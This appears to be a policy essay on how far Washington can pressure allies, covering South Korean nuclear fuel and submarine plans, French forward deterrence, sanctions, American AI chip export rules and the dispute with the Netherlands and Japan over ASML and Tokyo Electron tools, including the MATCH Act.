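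Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said that Seoul wanted enrichment and reprocessing for purely economic reasons, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* objects that both would enable South Korea to make bomb material while the country is debating whether to build a bomb. Wi may be sincere, but a later government would inherit the plants and would not be bound by his reasons.

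So far these are mostly promises. Officials from the two countries met in June 2026 and planned a second round of talks for July, but by 24 November they had not set a date, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's new security team faces strains with US, tensions with North Korea* (2026). On 6 November the South Korean arms procurement agency approved a strategy for the first submarine, although the country has no agreed supply of fuel for it. The agency plans to launch the vessel in the mid-2030s, and a minister has put the cost of the programme at about 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*.

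The fact sheet also covered South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. South Korea's first vice foreign minister told lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters", according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). Nuclear technology that Washington once withheld to prevent proliferation is now part of a wider negotiation, in which a president might trade it for something he values more.

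### A second protector for Europe

European governments have looked for more protection from France instead of building their own nuclear weapons. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and said that France would stop publishing the total, according to the Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. He also offered allies what he called forward deterrence, under which France may station nuclear-capable Rafale jets at their bases and the allies can support French nuclear forces with conventional troops, early warning and intelligence.

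By October ten countries had joined, including Britain, Germany, Poland and every Nordic NATO member except Iceland, according to *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Italy declined. France negotiates with each partner separately, has given none of them an explicit guarantee and keeps every decision about nuclear use for itself.

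German policy has changed slightly in practice. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in February that he did not want Germany to think about having its own nuclear weapons, and pointed to the treaties that forbid them (MIA, *Merz rules out German nuclear armament*, 2026). In March he and Macron set up a nuclear steering group. French Rafales visited the Nörvenich air base in July, in what the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) called the "first operational step". The aircraft practised refuelling in the air and did not simulate a nuclear attack, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank. The two leaders insist that their cooperation will "add to, not substitute for" NATO's nuclear arrangements, under which Germany hosts American bombs.

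Talk of a German nuclear bomb still comes mainly from commentators. OSW, a think tank, notes that the political parties have ruled it out and the public rejects it, although that could change if the United States withdrew its nuclear umbrella. It also cites a Forsa poll in which 64 percent of Germans wanted Europe to develop its own deterrent, which is a different proposal from a German bomb.

Polish politicians have gone further in their public statements. Prime Minister Donald Tusk hinted early in 2026 that Poland might seek its own deterrent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Tusk hints Poland could seek own nuclear deterrent*, and former president Andrzej Duda told Euronews (2026) in September that he would like Poland to have nuclear weapons. In practice, Tusk's government has joined the French scheme and held a first meeting with French officials on 10 July. It also wants to take part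 in NATO's nuclear sharing, but the deputy defence minister said Poland did not want warheads on its territory, as Fakti.bg's *Poland does not plan to deploy nuclear warheads on its territory* reports. President Karol Nawrocki's office criticised this refusal, and his foreign policy adviser doubts that France has enough weapons to protect Poland.

He has a point, since France has about 290 operational warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States. Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, told the Wall Street Journal that the French scheme was probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the scheme's success depends on NATO's existing arrangements continuing. The scheme could also change after the French election in spring 2027,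 because polls put Marine Le Pen ahead and her party is sceptical of European commitments.

Reliable French protection would reduce American leverage without necessarily leading to more bombs. An ally with a second protector loses less if Washington leaves, but it also has less need of its own weapon. Suppose French protection lowers V from 30 to 8 while L stays at 15. With p at 0.6, the expected loss is 9, which is just enough to keep the ally from acquiring a weapon, even though Washington would have much less influence over it than before.

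### Sanctions that lose their force

American sanctions hurt because so many countries sell to American customers and use American banks. Each time Washington imposes sanctions, other governments have a reason to look for different markets, lenders and currencies, and those that find alternatives have less to lose the next time. But a government that has seen others punished is also more likely to take a threat of sanctions seriously.

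Which effect is larger depends on how easily states can find alternatives. Suppose repeated sanctions raise the probability of being sanctioned, p, from 0.6 to 0.9 and lower the loss from sanctions, L, from 40 to 25. The expected loss then falls only from 24 to 22.5. If L falls to 10 instead, the expected loss is only 9, and a state that values the bomb at 10 builds it.

In a 2019 commentary for CNAS, Miller argues that non-proliferation sanctions are losing value because Washington keeps punishing states that have accepted limits, as it did with Iraq and Iran. He cites the sanctions expert Richard Nephew, who warns that targets have little reason to change if nothing they do will satisfy the governments punishing them. In the earlier model, such punishment raises q, the chance that a state suffers the penalty even if it complies.

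Miller therefore wants presidents to consult Congress more closely, so that a successor is less likely to undo a nuclear agreement. He also wants sanctions relief to arrive quickly, perhaps with the help of government export credits, and thinks Washington should sometimes lift sanctions it imposed over other disputes too. These measures would give a target country more reason to comply, but they would have less effect on one that had already replaced its American customers and banks.

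Iran's enrichment since 2019 and its refusal to let inspectors return to its damaged sites broadly fit his argument. But American and Israeli bombing gives Iran a separate reason to keep inspectors out, so broken promises of sanctions relief don't fully explain its refusal. Iran is also still willing to bargain. In July, France and Germany welcomed a memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States that Pakistan and Qatar had helped arrange.

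The evidence that allies are leaving American markets is weaker. When Trump imposed tariffs, South Korea promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. The tariffs gave Seoul a reason to look elsewhere, much as non-proliferation sanctions would, but it tied itself more closely to America instead. France and Germany did resolve in July to "reduce our strategic dependencies", mainly by strengthening Europe's defence industry, but it will take years to see whether they succeed.

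### What still holds allies back

South Korea's submarine plan shows how exposed an ally can remain to American leverage. Seoul plans to make the fuel at home from imported low-enriched uranium, but it has not named a supplier and is negotiating with Washington over supply. Its existing nuclear agreement with the United States covers only civilian uses, so it is seeking a separate military one, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). Congress will examine any such agreement. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and four Democratic senators had already warned Trump in January against giving Seoul potential nuclear capabilities, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*.

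South Korea must also agree with the IAEA on how to verify that none of the submarine fuel goes into weapons, since ordinary inspections don't work on a vessel that spends months at sea. No country has yet concluded such an arrangement. China argued at the agency's November board meeting that all member states should have a say in it, while the United States backed direct talks between the agency and Seoul (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). A South Korean foreign ministry official said that Washington would not provide nuclear material if those talks went badly (Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*). Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in June that even talk of a South Korean bomb could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US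 nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

The trade bargain works in a similar way. South Korean exporters benefit from lower tariffs, which Washington could raise again. So an ally that doubts American protection may still have more to lose than the 15 in the example.

Monteiro and Debs emphasise the danger that an enemy will attack in the years before the weapon is finished, and this may be the strongest restraint. Suppose that V is 30 and the expected punishment is 9, but the ally also faces a 50 percent chance of an attack that would inflict a loss of 50. The attack adds an expected loss of 25, which brings the total to 34. This exceeds V, so the ally abstains even though American threats alone would not have stopped it.

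This restraint weakens as an ally gets closer to a bomb. If the ally could finish one quickly, the chance of an attack might fall to 20 percent and the total expected loss to 19, and it would go ahead. An enrichment plant could shorten the dangerous period for South Korea, and would also let it make reactor fuel it now imports. By allowing a plant, Washington would weaken two of the restraints that still work on an ally that has lost faith in American protection. So far Washington has promised only to support a process that leads to enrichment, and Seoul still needs American consent before it can begin enriching.

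## What allies depend on in AI, and what could be cut off

South Korea's reactors need a steady supply of imported fuel. A large AI data centre in Seoul or Paris relies on American technology, but its chips keep working for years after the last delivery. If a company instead rents an AI model over the internet, it loses access to it as soon as the supplier closes its account. Washington's leverage therefore depends on which American products an ally uses as well as how many.

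### From chip design to model

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators used outside China, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to project the circuit patterns onto silicon.

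Each of the three companies controls a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off others' access to it. TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, so Washington relies on two of its partners for the chips it might withhold from the others.

The finished chips go into servers in data centres. A data centre's owner can use the computing power or rent it out as a cloud service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, are the largest cloud providers outside China. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so customers never hold a copy. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own chips.

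Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* counts 40 notable AI models from American institutions and three from European ones, and puts private AI investment in the United States at $159 billion in 2025. These figures show where the industry is, but not how much an ally would lose if it were cut off. A bank that could switch to a slightly older model within a week would lose little, even if every notable model were American.

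### How soon a cut-off would hurt

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so an Nvidia chip is covered even if it goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a European data centre. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can also act fast, as it did when it released that revision on 16 November, put it into force on the 19th and invited comments afterwards.

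Cloud services are harder to restrict through export law, because the customer uses a chip without receiving it. But under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can forbid American companies to deal with particular foreign people, companies or governments.

| What an ally could lose | American legal power | Who would act | When it would hurt |
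|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Export licences, including for chips made abroad | BIS | Deliveries stop within days, but the damage builds up over years |
| Use of chips it already has | A licence if their use changes, though lawyers question part of this power | BIS | Only if the owner obeys, since the chips still run |
| American cloud services | Emergency sanctions | The president, through the Treasury and the cloud companies | At once |
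| Access to private American models | Emergency sanctions | The president, through the Treasury and the model developers | At once |
| Open-weight models it has downloaded | None that could remove the copies | Nobody | Not at all |

If Washington stopped selling chips to an ally, the harm would be small at first but large later, as competitors added computing power and the ally's own chips failed. As an invented example, suppose the ally and its competitors each start with 100 units of computing power, the competitors double theirs every year, and a tenth of the ally's chips fail each year. After one year the ally has 90 units and its competitors have 200. After three years it has 73 and they have 800. Companies that only run existing models might barely notice the first year, but a laboratory trying to train the best model in the world would soon fall behind.

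In Keohane and Nye's terms, an ally is sensitive to a loss of cloud services because the loss would hurt it before it could adjust. Its vulnerability to a chip embargo depends on whether it finds another supplier while the chips it already has still work.

The earlier model helps to compare the two threats. Suppose an ally values an unrestricted AI programme at 10. It would lose 40 if Washington cut off its cloud services, but Washington would hesitate to shut down an ally's hospitals and banks over a dispute about AI, so p is only 0.1. The expected loss is 4, which is less than 10, so the ally ignores the threat. A chip embargo is more credible, with p at 0.6. If the ally expects the embargo to last a year and expects to lose 5 from it, the expected loss is 3, and it ignores this threat too. If it expects the embargo to last four years and expects to lose 25, the expected loss is 15, and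 it complies.

On these invented figures, the chip embargo works only if the ally expects it to outlast the current dispute, and perhaps the current president. The threat to cut off cloud access resembles a threat to withdraw troops, which is severe but awkward to carry out. The chip embargo is more like the 1975 threat to South Korea's reactor credits, which put future plans at risk but didn't affect existing contracts.

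### Two attempts at worldwide licensing

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions and limits that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

Countries in the top tier could buy the chips without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its members besides the United States as Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and a dozen countries in western and northern Europe. Israel and several NATO allies, including Poland, Greece and Portugal, were in the middle tier with most of the world. The bottom tier, which included China, could not buy the chips at all.

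According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a buyer in the middle tier could import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators without a licence. Buyers without special approval could import a combined 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could import up to 320,000. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced private models.

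Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its first draft of a replacement, which reached other government agencies in late February 2026, went further in one respect, because companies would have needed American permission for almost every export of AI accelerators, including to the 18 favoured partners. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that this would give Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI facilities, and on what conditions.

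The draft rule would have set stricter conditions for larger orders. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a quick review. Buyers of more would have had to disclose their business activities and might have had to admit American inspectors. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* adds that firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances. For orders of 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centres or make promises about security.

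The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official attributed this to disagreement within the administration over how to combine American dominance in AI with national security. In 14 months, two administrations had each designed a licensing system that covered allies, but neither had put one into operation. Allies would consider this record when deciding how seriously to take a future threat.

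### What Washington asked for in return

The investment condition came from deals Washington had already made in the Gulf. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and several of their neighbours, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The controls were meant to keep the chips from China, but they also gave Washington licences to bargain with.

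Chip licences for the UAE required it to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Such terms would tie up capital that a smaller ally might not have. Tom's Hardware concluded that they would double the price of the chips for other countries, but that overstates the cost, because an investor in an American data centre owns an asset that may earn money.

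In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that the Emirati government and approved companies such as G42 could then import AI chips without individual licences. The Commerce Department cited the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. Through these bargains, the UAE got more computing power, and the United States got investment and more control over where the chips went.

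In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of US partners, to secure supply chains for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands had joined by June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

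In *Forging a Pax Silica*, the policy analyst Leicht describes the bargain as access to American AI in exchange for what allies are good at, such as chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. He thinks mutual need could make alliances more stable than shared values have. But he sees why allies might distrust the offer. The United States is trying to build up the same industries at home, so allies may expect that it will eventually stop needing them.

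Washington has also linked technology to other disputes. Leicht cites reports that it stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. An ally has less reason to comply if it expects new demands afterward. Miller made the same criticism of nuclear sanctions.

At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Washington asked its partners to support "pro-innovation regulation" of AI, and thirty-five countries signed a separate statement doing so. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, endorses policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, had earlier said that the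 United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

It is unclear how much dependence on the United States influenced the governments that signed. Many governments want AI investment anyway, and the statement requires little of them. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

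### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

American controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this, and is the most far-reaching attempt so far to control what foreign companies do with chips they already own.

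An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

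TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, the number given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), noting that the Diffusion Rule let a company receive more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

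A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work. The operator also has to check who owns its customers. If the operator will not give the exporter enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them.

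BIS also claims authority over chips that companies have already installed. If a data centre begins to provide more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they risk losing access to future exports. The penalty works only if they want more chips, because Washington cannot switch off the ones they have.

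This part of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to say providing computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority, but Congress never passed it. BIS now says some remote use has been illegal since 2023.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the UAE to this list, with an exception for approved entities, but the rule's official summary names only the five countries above. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since the privileges the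 UAE gained in July were for its government and approved companies.

The new requirement covers Singapore even though it is an American partner. On 15 November, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. BIS released the rule the next day. Israel signed the same declaration, yet Holland & Knight expects the rule to immediately disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips who don't already have American approval.

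BIS also threatens governments directly. The official text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their exports to the United States, require licences for their chips or lower their status under American export controls. As with the nuclear sanctions laws of the 1970s, a government can read the possible penalties in advance, but BIS can still choose whether to impose any of them.

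### Whether Washington has made an ally limit its own AI

None of these measures required an ally to slow AI development for the sake of safety. The November rule restricts what an allied data centre may do for Chinese customers. A European operator can still buy American chips and train a model of any size for a European company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Washington wanted money from the Gulf states and lighter regulation from the signatories of the June statement.

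The Diffusion Rule came closest to a limit on allies. Its caps would have limited how much computing power Poland or Israel could import, and so how far their companies could go in training large models. But Washington never enforced it, and it would have left the richest allies free to buy what they wanted. The draft of March 2026 would have let American officials inspect large data centres in every allied country. Inspections would have helped enforce a limit, but the draft set no ceiling on what an ally could build and instead tied the largest orders to investment and security.

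There is much less evidence on AI than on the nuclear cases. Dependence on American chips has helped Washington get investment and cooperation against China, but those demands let the partner keep building AI. An ally asked to give up a model it considered vital would have more reason to resist. Washington also has not had to persuade an ally that the United States would accept a similar limit, which would matter if the aim were to restrain everyone.

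### Hubs that can watch and exclude

Those who think American leverage is strong can point to how few companies the whole system runs through. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of power. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains from joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

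The November rule is meant to do both. BIS can learn who is using large amounts of computing power by making exporters ask foreign data centres about their customers, and it can stop a data centre from expanding by refusing a licence. If Washington wanted to limit an ally's AI, the information might be as useful as the power to refuse licences.

Just Security argues that losing access to AI will hurt countries more as they use it in power grids, finance, health care and defence. A few companies can already extend or withdraw that access, and their home governments can put pressure on them. Hosting AI infrastructure locally offers limited protection. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies operate key facilities there and must obey American law.

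American chips are especially hard for an ally to replace, much harder than a cloud provider. A new designer would need TSMC or another advanced manufacturer to make its chips, and American export controls could cover those chips too if they were made with American technology. China's Huawei sells AI chips, but limits on the chipmaking tools China can buy have made it difficult to produce enough good ones.

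### Alternatives and the reasons to doubt the threat

An ally can already protect itself against losing access to an American model by keeping copies of open-weight models on its own servers and switching to them if Washington cuts it off. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best private American ones by months rather than years. That gap would be only a nuisance for most office work, but it would matter more in fields such as cyber defence, where an attacker might have the better model.

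These copies still need chips, so they weaken the fast threat but not the slow one. Relying on Chinese developers for later versions would also create a new dependence. Just Security notes that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export, so a government that replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones could face the same kind of pressure from Beijing.

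Several governments are building their own alternatives. France's defence ministry has hired the French developer Mistral AI and wants to keep military intelligence on French servers. South Korea has HyperCLOVA X, a large language model trained on Korean language and culture. France and the UAE agreed in February 2025 on a one-gigawatt data centre in France and joint investment of up to $50 billion. These projects reduce the risk that an American company will close an account, but the countries still depend on American hardware, including the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses.

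Just Security considers complete self-sufficiency out of reach for almost every country. It recommends that friendly states sign agreements guaranteeing access, modeled on the International Energy Agency, whose members have held emergency oil reserves since the 1970s. A chip reserve would be less useful than an oil reserve because chips become outdated quickly, but it would still give an ally time to bargain. Just Security also advises countries to become indispensable at some stage of the supply chain. The Netherlands and Taiwan already are, so if the United States threatened to cut off their chips, it could lose access to the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make its own.

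American policy gives allies another reason to doubt the threat of a cut-off. The Trump administration wants other countries to build their economies on American AI and runs an export programme to promote it. Every cut-off would make American products look riskier to the customers the administration is trying to win. Leicht expects the politics to become harder as AI grows from perhaps 1 percent of an ally's economy to 20 percent, because voters will pay more attention to who controls it. An ally would then lose far more in a break with the United States, but its government might find it much harder to be seen giving in.

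## The Netherlands and Japan: pressure over chipmaking tools

The Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling several kinds of chipmaking machine to China, largely at Washington's request, and Japan has restricted its own toolmakers too. The Dutch did this even though they should have been well placed to resist American pressure, since nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. These disputes are the closest modern test of American leverage over allies in AI hardware, but an imperfect one, because Washington wanted both countries to give up sales to China and did not ask them to limit AI at home.

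### What ASML and Tokyo Electron make

A lithography machine can print finer circuits with light of a shorter wavelength. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image.

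Chipmakers can still make advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this is slow and ruins more chips. *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that only about 40 percent of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, nevertheless uses the method to make AI accelerators for Huawei.

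Lithography is only one step in making a chip. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, etch the circuits and deposit thin layers of material. It supplies nearly all the coating machines that chipmakers use alongside EUV. In etching and deposition it competes with American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so if the United States banned them from selling to China, their Chinese customers could switch to Tokyo Electron. Washington therefore needed cooperation from Japan as well as the Netherlands.

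### How American law reaches a foreign machine

American export law can apply to a machine built in the Netherlands because of its parts. For exports to China, it usually applies if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the machine's value. Suppose a machine costs €100 million and contains €15 million of such parts. Under the 25 percent limit, its sale to China doesn't require an American licence. If Washington lowers the limit to zero for that kind of machine, it does.

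The foreign direct product rule covers a machine that is the direct product of American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It applies regardless of how many American parts the machine contains. American law can also forbid American citizens, wherever they live, from servicing a machine.

ASML would find it hard to ignore any of these rules. Its light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, and it needs American customers. But the United States relies on ASML too. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by the newsletter Amuse on X, notes that Intel designed its next manufacturing process to accommodate ASML's most advanced EUV machines. Cutting off ASML's supply of parts would therefore also hurt the American chip industry.

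### From a cancelled sale to the controls of 2023

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship its first EUV machine to China. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale but could not forbid it, because the machine contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte instead, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, according to Amuse on X. The licence lapsed in 2019, the Dutch did not renew it, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes the American pressure as heavy, but neither it nor Amuse on X mentions a specific penalty.

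The demand was easier to meet than later ones. ASML lost a sale it had not yet completed, but it could still sell DUV machines to Chinese customers.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and American tools for making them. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rules did not cover most Dutch and Japanese exports. American toolmakers therefore lost business that foreign competitors could take, and Washington pressed both governments to adopt similar controls.

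The three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not publish it, so its terms have to be inferred from the rules that followed. In March Japan announced that it would require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, coating, etching and inspecting wafers. These controls took effect on 23 July. Japanese companies could export to 42 friendly countries and territories under simpler procedures. China was not among them, though Japan did not name it as the target.

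The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. ASML already had licences to deliver some of these machines until the end of the year. On 1 January 2024 it disclosed that the government had partly revoked one of these licences, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

The United States got controls from both allies, but only after almost a year, and Chinese companies bought equipment in the meantime. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. The article cites an estimate that Chinese plants have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. Most of these purchases were legal. The two allies had agreed to a narrower ban than the United States wanted, and China could still make AI accelerators,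 though at a higher cost.

### Older machines and repairs

In October 2023 the United States stopped waiting for Dutch agreement on two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It lowered the threshold for American content to zero, so that any American content in these machines let it refuse a licence for their sale to advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require its own licences for both models. According to Amuse on X, ASML told shareholders that licensing decisions would move from the American government to the Dutch one.

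The Netherlands had given up some freedom to trade but recovered the right to decide each export licence application. Washington had shown that it could start controlling Dutch exports on its own and then persuade the Dutch to take over the controls.

The next dispute was about servicing. Lithography machines need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, so a country can still affect how well the machines it has already sold work by ending this support. In 2024 American officials asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing at advanced Chinese plants. According to press reports that July, the officials warned that they might otherwise use the foreign direct product rule against companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

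Neither country agreed to a general ban on servicing. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking tools made abroad, but it still exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because both had their own controls. It did not exempt tools made in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

The exemption rewarded the two allies for the controls they had already adopted. It also set a precedent that could be used against them, because the Commerce Department's rule would cover their machines if the department withdrew the exemption. Washington could therefore still use the July threat, but the allies had learned that it would accept less than it had asked for.

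### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties decided that this was not enough, and in April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies that make chipmaking tools a deadline to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their exports.

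The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, by 36 votes to 8 according to Amuse on X. The 150-day deadline often given in press reports is from the Senate version. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the text prepared for the House committee's vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

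| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Condition for imposing controls on an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm national security | Officials cannot certify that every allied supplier has matched the controls |
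| Expiry | None stated | Five years after enactment |

Both versions apply to new machines and to servicing, which they define to include training, remote troubleshooting and software updates. The Senate bill covers every immersion DUV machine and names Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers as companies of special concern. Both versions exempt existing plants in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as South Korean memory makers.

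The bills would also extend American law further than the older rules do. A foreign machine could be subject to American controls if it had any American content, or if it contained a chip presumably designed or made with controlled American technology. Modern lithography machines contain many chips, and most chip designers use American software, so almost any such machine would qualify. Washington could also restrict the machines indirectly by controlling essential components, such as the deep ultraviolet light sources listed in the House text.

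Washington could lift its own controls if an ally later adopted matching ones, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its policy. This provision resembles the promise that Gerzhoy thinks a threat needs. The Senate bill also describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the best route, though neither text specifies what the allies would get.

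Supporters wanted to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, said on 25 November that she expected the act to be included (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Congress had still not decided in early December.

### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the bill for months. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington in June, the cabinet's second visit in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry said publicly that each country was responsible for its own security and export policy. It called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom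 Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

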